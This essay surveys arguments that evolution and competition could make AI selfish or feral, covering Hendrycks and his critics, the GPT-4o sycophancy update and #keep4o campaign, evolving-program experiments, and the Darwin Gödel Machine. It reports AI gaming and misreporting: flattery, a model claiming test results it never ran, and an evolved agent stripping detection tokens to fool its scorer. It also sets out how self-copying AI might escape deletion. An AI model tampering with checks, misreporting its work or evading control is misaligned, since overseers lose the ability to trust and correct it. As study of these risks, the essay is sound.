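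Sperber's third requirement is especially important for AI because all sessions of a model share what it learned in training. If a chatbot reads a few lines of mystical talk from another chatbot and continues in the same style, it may be drawing on that training rather than copying, like the man who heard "Happy Birthday" through the wall. To find out, a researcher can change a detail in the source, such as an invented name, and check whether the change appears in the second chatbot's output and then in the output of a third that reads the second. If the chatbots revert to the usual version instead, it probably comes from the model's training.

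The claim also needs an advantage measurable independently of the spread, and evidence that this advantage explains more of the spread than the item's usefulness to users or to the company that runs the chatbot does. If thousands of chatbots share a habit because they run on the same weights, each got it directly from one source, as passengers get departure times from Edmonds's bus timetable. There are no long lineages in which variants could accumulate, and the developer can remove the habit from all the chatbots by changing the model.

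## The argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans

In a 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that companies and armed forces will adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and that the agents that spread most will be selfish. A developer who can remove a habit from every chatbot by changing one model has more power than any animal breeder, but Hendrycks expects competition to take much of that power away. His critics mostly accept that AI evolves, but disagree with him about who decides which AIs get copied and what follows from that.

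### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. AI agents will differ from one another.
2. New agents will keep many features of earlier ones.
3. Some variants will spread more than others, partly because of their traits.
4. Competition between companies and between states will weaken people's control over which variants spread.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, except under special conditions.
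6. Those conditions will not hold between AIs and humans.

If all six are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish towards humans.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, which AI systems already meet. Features carry over even when a company trains a new model from scratch, because the company reuses designs, data and training environments. Hendrycks uses web browsers to show that software can spread by merit. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to avoid and impossible to remove, but users left because web pages broke in it. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

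For the fourth premise he tells a story about the future. Companies begin by letting AI write emails and, after months without a mistake, stop checking its work. Later they give it vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire, because rivals who do so move faster. Most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but a few tell them not to get caught. An agent told not to get caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can and a little more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Companies will also drop an agent they can easily switch off more readily than one their daily operations depend on, so the agents that remain will tend to be hard to remove. Since a generation of AIs might last only minutes, the population could change very quickly.

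Hendrycks accepts that people might always control which AIs spread, or that kind AIs might spread best. He thinks both are unlikely unless people work to bring them about.

### A broad sense of "selfish"

Hendrycks uses "selfish" as some biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. In ordinary speech, the word means caring too little about others. Cuckoos are selfish in Hendrycks's sense, as are lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals. So is a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder, because its surviving relatives carry much of the same information. For the same reason, he calls an AI selfish if it helps other AIs but not humans.

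This definition is broad. His examples include an AI that does a job so well that people lose theirs, one that says "ouch", and one so charming that its users would be outraged at a proposal to destroy it. By that standard, the power loom was selfish towards handloom weavers. The most influential AIs will have spread widely, which almost always leaves someone worse off, so in this broad sense the conclusion is nearly true by definition.

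It becomes alarming only if the AIs also deceive their operators, gather power or resist being switched off. Hendrycks notes that selfishness does not entail gathering power or resisting being switched off, because an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for them. The danger therefore depends on whether deception and rule-breaking help AIs spread in the markets where companies will use them. Hendrycks uses his story about the looser rule to argue that they do, but he leaves out what happens when an agent gets caught.

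### Why kinship and reciprocity might not help

Biologists have identified several conditions under which animals can evolve to help each other. Hendrycks reviews them and finds none that would protect humans from much more capable AIs.

Kinship is the best understood explanation for the evolution of altruism. According to a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when r × b is greater than c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is how many offspring the relative gains, and c is how many the helper loses. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours helping if the relative gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between an AI and a human r is practically zero, so no benefit is large enough. But two AIs with the same code may be as closely related as identical twins, so kin selection could make AIs favour one another over people.

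Reciprocity can work between unrelated individuals. One helps another and gets help back later, or earns a good reputation and gets help from third parties. But it works only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks expects that advanced AIs would have as little reason to cooperate with people. Group selection, in which groups of helpers outcompete other groups, would favour cooperation between humans and AIs only if mixed groups did better than groups of AIs alone, so the humans would have to contribute something. Even then, group selection can make animals vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

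He also considers whether very intelligent AIs would discover that harming people is wrong. That would require that reasoning can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs act on them. He thinks it would be reckless to bet on all three. He has more hope for better training incentives, for modules that block unacceptable actions as a conscience might, and for coalitions of AIs that restrain any AI that seeks too much power.

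These points are sensible for AIs that no longer need people, but at present people build the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide which models to run. A model that loses human approval loses nearly everything that gets it copied, which is a strong form of reciprocity even without any awareness on the model's part. The sixth premise therefore depends on the fourth, because humans have something to offer AIs as long as they control copying, and may not if they lose that control.

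### Darwinian spaces

Maarten Boudry, who had earlier defended the idea of mind parasites, and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that these conditions are a bare minimum and that populations can meet them while evolving in very different ways.

They describe the differences using "Darwinian spaces", a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Each evolving population is a point in an abstract space, and each dimension measures how closely its evolution resembles the clearest cases in nature in one respect. They give these examples of dimensions:

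- **Fidelity of copying.** In the clearest cases it is high, but not so high that no new variants appear.
- **Smoothness of the fitness landscape.** On a smooth landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness, so a lineage can improve step by step. On a rugged one, a small change may be disastrous.
- **Reproductive specialisation.** In animals, egg and sperm cells pass on genes to the next generation, and the rest of the body does not.
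- **Dependence on intrinsic features.** Fitness may reflect an individual's own characteristics or its luck and surroundings.

Populations that differ greatly from the clear cases of natural selection still evolve. Slime moulds, for example, have no sharp division between reproductive and other cells. Empires grow and shrink without producing recognisable offspring. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but never mutate.

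AI development is hard to place on some of these dimensions. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so new variants will probably come from designers more than from copying errors, but Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say which. A model's success depends partly on its own qualities and partly on its owner, since a popular product's default model will get a lot of use whatever its qualities. On reproductive specialisation, AI looks surprisingly similar to animals, because companies copy a model's weights while its sessions usually end without descendants. The division isn't strict, however, because companies also train new versions on users' reactions to the old ones.

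The philosophers then discuss differences in how variation arises and how traits pass on.

| | Clearest cases in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small mutations and recombinations | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals and published research |
| Source of new variants | Undirected mutation | Engineers who can partly predict the effects |
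| Choice of what to copy | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

They argue that natural selection weakens as lineages become tangled and changes become large. But tangled inheritance can also help harmful traits spread. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, which makes resistance spread faster. Similarly, a profitable but harmful trick could pass between companies that share no code, because one company's engineers notice what another's product does. Whether inheritance is tangled therefore does not determine whether the AIs become dangerous. The last row of the table matters much more, and Boudry and Friederich agree that it is the most consequential.

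### Dogs, cats and the meaning of "feral"

Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. But people kill dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding, and most breeds have become meek and obedient. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates.

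Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His first three premises establish natural selection in a minimal sense that includes dog breeding. But he supports the premise that selection produces selfishness with examples of lions, cuckoos and other wild animals, which nobody breeds. Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix, citing Godfrey-Smith's view that biologists can ignore the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich accept this as a point about definitions, but reply that the distinction is crucial for predicting how AIs will behave.

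By this standard, commercial AI models are domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4, which did not outcompete other models in the wild and copy itself with small variations. Domesticated models can still be dangerous, since some armies want lethal machines, just as some breeders want fighting dogs. In *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post about the article, Boudry (2025) adds that breeding has its limits even where everyone wants docile animals. After thousands of years, cattle still kick and fight if they are not stunned before slaughter. He thinks AI developers should go further than cattle breeders and leave no trace of an instinct for self-preservation.

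One objection is that an AI, unlike cattle, might know what its developers are looking for and behave well until they release it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it.

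That answer is only partly convincing. Training could accidentally produce a model that behaves well under test conditions and badly elsewhere, with no plan to deceive. If a test cannot distinguish this model from a reliable one, both will pass, and testing will favour neither. So the objection need not be circular, but it does require the flawed model's hidden behaviour to make it more successful in use, since otherwise selection would not make it more common.

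If AIs began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would become feral, meaning that humans would no longer choose which variants reproduced. Both sides agree that this would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of competition for computing power and money could produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off, which they consider a grave danger. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army that breeds robot soldiers by leaving millions of robots in a walled jungle to fight for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to make more of themselves. Because of this danger, Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

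They add that very intelligent feral AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case it would not be blind either. This is correct, but an AI that deliberately designs more ruthless successors is no safer than one that evolves them.

Boudry reports that working together changed both his and Friederich's views. Friederich, who had been much more worried about AI than Boudry, now worries less that evolution will make it selfish, though he still fears other disasters. Boudry now takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

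### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related objection in *The Resource Frame* (2026). He argues that biological selection acts on whole organisms, which must keep themselves alive to reproduce, so all of an animal's abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters (its weights) to reduce its errors on a set of tasks, and developers choose architectures, training procedures and datasets by how useful the resulting models are. Neither process rewards a system for keeping itself running.

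An animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations, whereas the errors a model makes during training determine how it is adjusted next. It can also be unclear what would count as the surviving individual, since a single product may briefly run dozens of models, none of which persists from one task to the next.

Drexler allows that AI models may sometimes act as if they wanted to survive. They learn from text written by people, who do want to survive, and can reproduce that behaviour when a situation prompts it. Training by trial and error, or designing an agent to pursue one goal for a long time, could have a similar effect. He regards these as risks of particular methods, which developers can change, rather than drives that come with intelligence.

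This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct from training alone. It is a weaker reply to the argument about markets, because selection continues after training. Companies choose which finished models to release, customers choose which to use, and regulators may ban some. These choices do act on whole systems, and a trait can help a system get through them without being aimed at survival. For example, an agent that is hard to replace will last longer, whether or not anything in it represents its own future.

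Drexler sees a danger in that kind of selection too. He compares AI models to livestock bred to be useful and pleasing, and fears that AI will become so good at giving people what they seem to want that it damages their judgement and values. He cites social media feeds, which companies tuned to hold attention, as a system that did what its makers selected it to do and still caused harm. Hendrycks lists a similar trait, appearing useful to the user, among those that help AIs spread. The two disagree about whether a drive for power will accompany this trait.

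### When competition overrides the breeder

Hendrycks answers the comparison with dogs by arguing that AI developers are not free to choose which traits to breed for, because a company that insists on safer but less effective agents will lose to one that does not. He concludes that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that by the time people want to change course, they may depend on the agents too much to do so, as they now depend on an internet whose designers gave little thought to security.

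If choosing what sells counts as natural selection, the fourth premise is easy to establish, but the fifth then needs new evidence, because lions and cuckoos evolved without anyone choosing and are little guide to what happens when millions of customers choose under commercial pressure.

Boudry and Friederich look to other dangerous technologies for evidence of how competition affects safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy of any source, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its safety. Hendrycks can point to the history of AI in response. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers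 cared more about performance than transparency, so they moved to systems that learn for themselves, which are far more capable but which nobody fully understands.

The philosophers reply that people bred animals and plants successfully for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But they admit that this breeding sometimes went wrong. For example, some potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. They attribute the safety record of aviation and nuclear power to regulation, liability and customers who demanded safety, and accept that AI's many uses will make it harder to regulate.

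A plane crash is also impossible to miss, and it kills the airline's customers. Some harms from AI will be like that, but others will be hard to notice or will fall on people who never chose the product.

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted to see such considerations in a formal model. In April 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complained that Hendrycks, who by his account put the probability of doom above 80%, had offered only verbal arguments. Cowen wanted the model to reflect that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, and that few people want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include contracts that tie an AI's rewards to results, as employers do with workers they cannot watch. In economic theory, such a contract can achieve the best possible outcome if the worker is indifferent to risk, and a worse but often still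 useful one if not. These contracts work only if the AI values the reward, and it is doubtful that the systems Drexler describes would. Penalizing the company that runs the AI avoids this problem.

Even a very small model shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose that an agent that breaks rules earns its company an extra $10,000 a year if nobody catches it and costs the company $90,000 if somebody does. If the chance of being caught is q, the expected gain is

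10,000 × (1 − q) − 90,000 × q = 10,000 − 100,000q

This is positive only if q is below 10%. Above that, companies that care only about profit will prefer the honest agent, and competition will make them stricter. If two thirds of the damage falls on outsiders who cannot sue, getting caught costs the company $30,000, the expected gain becomes 10,000 − 40,000q, and rule-breaking is profitable when q is below 25%.

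So competition can help or hinder the breeder, depending on how often people detect the behaviour and who bears the consequences. The story about looser rules assumes that q is small, while the aviation example assumes that q is large and that the airline bears the consequences. Neither assumption will hold for every trait of every AI system.

What selection favours also depends on how buyers compare agents. If a buyer wants the agent that does best relative to rivals, as a trading firm or an army might, harm to a rival counts as a gain, and selection can favour aggression. It need not do so if the buyer only wants a job done well. The same kind of selection can also lead to different results depending on the starting population. In 2024 Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a game in which all players do better if everyone cooperates, but each is tempted not to. The game ran over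 several generations, and successful strategies could pass from one to the next. Agents running on Claude cooperated 80 to 90% of the time throughout, while those running on GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined, and those running on Gemini often stayed below 60%.

### Predictions for commercial models

Both sides have written mostly about the future, but their positions imply different things about the chatbots that companies already sell.

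| What to observe | If competition overrides developers | If developers keep control |
|---|---|---|
| A trait that users like and developers think harmful | It returns after each correction, or spreads to rivals' models | It stays rare once developers find it |
| Bad behaviour that is hard to test for | It gets worse as competition increases | It declines as developers add tests |
| A model that users do not want to lose | It stays in service, and successors take on its appeal | It leaves when the developer decides |

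The history of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, bears on all three. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users as one of its reward signals. These signals score the model's answers during training, and the model is then adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Users sometimes vote for agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signals weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

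Selection then favoured the new version a second time. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but results on the standard tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the company launched it.

This is selection for a harmful trait against the developer's stated wishes, since OpenAI's published guidelines discourage flattery. Selection acted on the model's parameters, as Drexler would expect, and also through the choice between finished versions. Hendrycks had warned two years earlier that training on human approval rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. He did not predict how quickly the company would reverse it. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, although trial users had preferred the new one.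 It also added tests for flattery and decided that behavioural problems could block future launches. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, also promised changes to training.

The case is ambiguous because the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Trial users may have liked those improvements and only tolerated the flattery.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

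When GPT-5 replaced the earlier version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, users protested on X under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these percentages may not hold for the millions of users who didn't post.

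*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reconstructs the dispute over GPT-4o's retirement using 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. In November 2025 a member of the company's technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

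Hendrycks partly anticipated this in 2023, when he wrote that charming AIs would make people emotionally dependent and provoke outrage at suggestions to destroy them. He classed such behaviour by AIs as selfish. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, likewise mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its removal. Users who liked GPT-4o's manner won it a reprieve, though the model did not have to want anything for that to happen.

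There are simpler explanations for at least part of the protest. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so many people had built habits and working methods around it, and they lost it without warning. Users of ordinary software also complain about such sudden changes. Lai found that many posts objected to the loss of choice. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o on the same day as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, it said that only GPT-4o deserved special context, which fits the idea that the model's charm mattered. But neither of the others had been the default for so long.

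The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite a campaign by the #keep4o movement. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision "a calculated breach of trust". OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates the model's appeal, because many of them could not select it. Still, GPT-4o went from the most prominent place in ChatGPT to a marginal one because OpenAI changed the default, and control over what most people see first is a large part of a breeder's power.

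OpenAI says that feedback about the model directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. A trait that users rewarded thus passed to later models, but it did so because engineers decided to include it. This doesn't show whether flattery came back with the warmth. A breeder who selects for one trait can get another without meaning to, as the growers of those potatoes did.

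So far, the GPT-4o case fits domestication by fallible breeders better than runaway selection. Users did reward traits OpenAI considered harmful, and their protests delayed the model's retirement, but OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days and the model itself within months. However, one company's decisions about one model are weak evidence about the industry, and OpenAI could act because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the product.

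The second row of the table is the harder test because it concerns behaviour that users and developers can easily miss. To check it, researchers would need to run the same tests on successive releases from several competing companies and see whether the scores get worse where competition is strongest. OpenAI's launch tests cannot supply the early scores for flattery because they did not measure it before May 2025.

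## Evolving programs and the 2026 warning about evolvable AI

Companies decide which commercial AI models to copy, so the chatbot market provides little evidence about what would evolve if nobody made that choice. Since about 1990, researchers have studied that question in simpler software. In their experiments, programs copy themselves, random errors produce variants, and some variants leave more copies than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold.

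### Tierra and Avida

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of short programs. He wrote the first program, called the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself.

1. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end and works out its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
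4. It releases the copy, which starts to run as a separate program, and then returns to step 2.

Ray (1995) explains that 48 of the 80 instructions do nothing when they run. They form twelve labels of four instructions each, and a program can find its own ends or its copying procedure by searching for the matching label. The search can continue into a neighbour's code, which any program may run but not overwrite. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, a "time slicer" shares out processor time, and a "reaper" makes room by deleting the oldest programs or those that have made the most errors.

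Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. Changing one instruction in the ancestor can produce a parasite by turning the label on the copying procedure into the label that marks a program's end. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. The shortened program has no copying procedure, but when it searches for one, it finds a neighbour's and runs that. It multiplies faster than its host because it has only about half as much to copy.

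Parasites need hosts, so their numbers fell when they crowded the hosts out. Some hosts evolved immunity. Others, which Ray called hyperparasites, used a parasite's processor time to copy themselves whenever the parasite ran their code. Programs that could multiply only in groups, by using one another's code, evolved later, and then cheats evolved that exploited the groups.

Nobody had selected for any of this. Ray wrote that freely evolving programs would find ways to exploit one another "that we would never think of". But Tierra made exploitation easier by letting programs run their neighbours' code. The parasites exploited only other programs, and Ray could switch off the computer at any time. Tierra is good evidence that exploitation evolves easily among replicators, but weak evidence about how they would behave toward the people who run them.

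Avida, which researchers at Caltech began in 1993, also starts from a hand-written program that copies itself. Each program has its own protected memory, so a parasite like Ray's could not use another program's code. Researchers can also reward a program for performing a calculation by giving it more processor time, which lets it copy itself more often.

In a 2003 article in *Nature*, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. They rewarded programs for performing nine logical operations on binary numbers. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two numbers have the same digit, multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine operations, but in none of another 50 when they rewarded only EQU. Some of the steps towards EQU were mutations that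 initially slowed reproduction.

A sophisticated strategy for escaping control would need this kind of gradual accumulation. The Avida result suggests that anyone who predicts such a strategy will evolve in AI should explain what the simpler steps towards it are and why selection would favor each one. In Avida, selection favored the simpler steps because people had decided to reward them.

### Self-copying code from random programs

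Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written program that copies itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random strings instead. Its main experiment used no score or reward. Each run contained 131,072 strings of 64 bytes, and only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In every round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again.

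Self-copying code took over the population within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. A lucky start was rarely the reason, since takeovers happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds. But the outcome depended on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a very simple language, no self-copying program appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

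Researchers first concluded that self-copying code arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. Some of them revised that view in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), using a new detector that could recognise a self-copying program before it spread. The interacting population produced its first self-copying program after about 5 million programs on average. Random generation took 29 million strings, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes were instructions. Random generation can therefore be faster than interaction if the strings contain a suitable mix of instructions and other bytes.

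When Knierim and colleagues restricted how programs could combine copied pieces of code, self-copying programs still appeared but did not take over. Similarly, an AI agent that can copy itself once gives rise to an evolving population only if there are also variants, room to spread and many rounds of copying.

### What makes AI "evolvable"

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, drew on such experiments. It was written by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They call AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

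The 2026 article on evolvable AI distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, so the AI is domesticated. In an ecosystem scenario, selection favors whatever helps a variant spread in an open environment, so the AI is feral. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a news summary of the article, gives current examples of breeding. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the instructions given to language models and keep the ones that work best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic arithmetic and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning.

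Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than living things. Unlike an animal, whose offspring do not inherit what it learned, an AI system can write an improvement into the version its successors start from. Developers can merge two models or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. A system that can program can search public code for a useful change instead of relying on chance mutations.

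For these reasons they consider evolvability a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. It also argues that AI and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert what people need to survive. That inference assumes nothing limits the system's growth. Tierra's programs also multiplied efficiently, but only within the memory Ray gave them.

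### Does imperfect control breed resistance?

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control of evolving AI would similarly favour variants that evade it.

This requires copies to differ in ways that affect the control. If every copy of a program is identical, deleting half of them does not make the rest harder to delete. The number of copies also matters. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* explains that the chance of bacteria escaping a built-in kill switch depends on both mutation rate and population size. If a single gene controls the switch, escape is almost certain in the huge populations found in a field.

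A smaller population may never get that far. Suppose an AI program makes three copies of itself, and defenders delete 80% of the copies before they can copy themselves. Each program then leaves 0.6 working copies on average, so every outbreak dies out, after an average of 7.5 copies including the deleted ones. If one copy in a million has a change that defeats the defence, 1,000 separate releases have about a 0.75% chance of producing such a variant. If defenders delete only half the copies, each program leaves 1.5 on average, the population grows, and by the time it has made a few million copies a resistant variant is very likely. That variant would leave twice as many working copies as the others and come to outnumber them.

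So control can be imperfect as long as it makes outbreaks shrink. Smallpox vaccination eradicated the disease without reaching everyone. The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It might be reasonable for random errors, but an AI that rewrites its own code to get past a particular defence could succeed far more often.

### A new major transition

Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in evolution in 1995. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts that they defined the transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. Critics objected that their eight examples lacked a common principle. Biologists have since shifted their emphasis to how new evolutionary individuals emerge, such as complex cells that formed from simpler ones.

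Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another such transition. According to The Brighter Side, they see early signs in adapters and merged models, which offer new ways to pass on traits, and in teams of agents that work as units. But they name two thresholds that AI has not crossed. People still maintain the systems, and companies' deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution. Szathmáry was less guarded in the press release, warning that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans".

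The case is easier to make under the 1995 definition, because AI changes how information is stored and passed on. Under the newer definition, a team of agents would count only if whole teams reproduced and later teams inherited the differences between earlier ones. Even then, the transition might happen entirely under human control, for example if a company kept copying its most profitable team.

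Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose a different transition in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They argue that people and AI may come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells and calls the idea speculative. In this scenario, AI could change the course of evolution without escaping from people.

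### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues argue that some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system designed to improve its own code.

It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring. The parent analyses its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a new version of its program, leaving the language model unchanged. The system then tests the new agent, adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, and discards it otherwise.

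After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine of trying several solutions and choosing the best. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems and the original agent 19.0%.

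As in Avida, the best agent's lineage included declines in performance, with two ancestors scoring worse than their own parents. The archive kept such agents available. When Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Hendrycks's critic Boudry classes this as domestication because people set the measure of success. He is right that people were in charge, since Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and the rules for picking parent agents, and the agents could not change either.

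But another of their experiments shows how little that can guarantee. The model sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to evolve an agent that prevented this. The agent's program marked every real use of a tool with special tokens. If the model reproduced those tokens in ordinary text, the scoring code counted it as faking. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the tokens, against instructions, so the scoring code no longer detected the faking. The highest score without such tampering was 1.67 out of 2.

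This cheat was visible because it changed a few lines of readable code. A similar change in a model's weights would be much harder to find.

### Many breeders or none

Müller and colleagues criticised Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication as too reassuring. Boudry answered in an essay, a version of which appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He condensed the essay into a commentary, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply from Müller and colleagues, and he then responded to their reply on his blog. Both sides think feral AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

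One objection from Müller and colleagues is that domestication requires central control. When a model's weights are public, anyone can copy and modify it. Its developer may have selected for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, and adversaries may favour versions useful for attacks. Müller and colleagues think this is more like ecology than animal husbandry.

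Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the crops and breeds of medieval Europe without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere. If adversaries breed harmful AIs, he blames their intentions, as he would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette.

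His point about different tastes holds only under some conditions. Suppose 70% of users prefer a trait and 30% prefer its absence. Among the 70%, variants with the trait leave 1.2 copies each and those without it leave 0.8, and these numbers are reversed among the 30%. If everyone chooses from the same pool, variants with the trait leave 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.08 copies on average and the others leave 0.92, so the trait still spreads, but more slowly than if all users preferred it. If each group breeds only from its own favourites, the population splits into different types, as dogs did. If nearly all platforms select for the same thing, such as holding users' attention, thousands of breeders may have much the same effect as one.

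Boudry's distinction still helps in deciding what to do. A government can fine a platform that breeds manipulative chatbots or change how much the platform earns from them, but neither measure would affect a feral population.

### Intelligence and docility

The three authors also argue that farm animals stayed controllable because breeders selected for traits such as milk or fur colour, which don't help an animal escape. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive ability, which may close the gap in intelligence that lets people stay in control.

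Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have made them stronger for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Neither comparison settles the matter. Dog breeders did select against aggression, which affects how easily dogs can be controlled, and developers can do the same with AI. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so its strength gives it no way to evade control, whereas an agent that can write software and use the internet has ways to do so, even if it has no tendency to use them.

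Selection for one trait changes another only if the two vary together, so the useful comparison is between more and less capable models that have had the same obedience training. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's claim that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour fits what people want. This is some evidence against the warning, but newer models have usually also had more obedience training, so their higher scores may come from that training rather than from greater capability.

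### Testing from the outside

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will increasingly have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour. They call tests of this behaviour "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's observable traits, and warn that the tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

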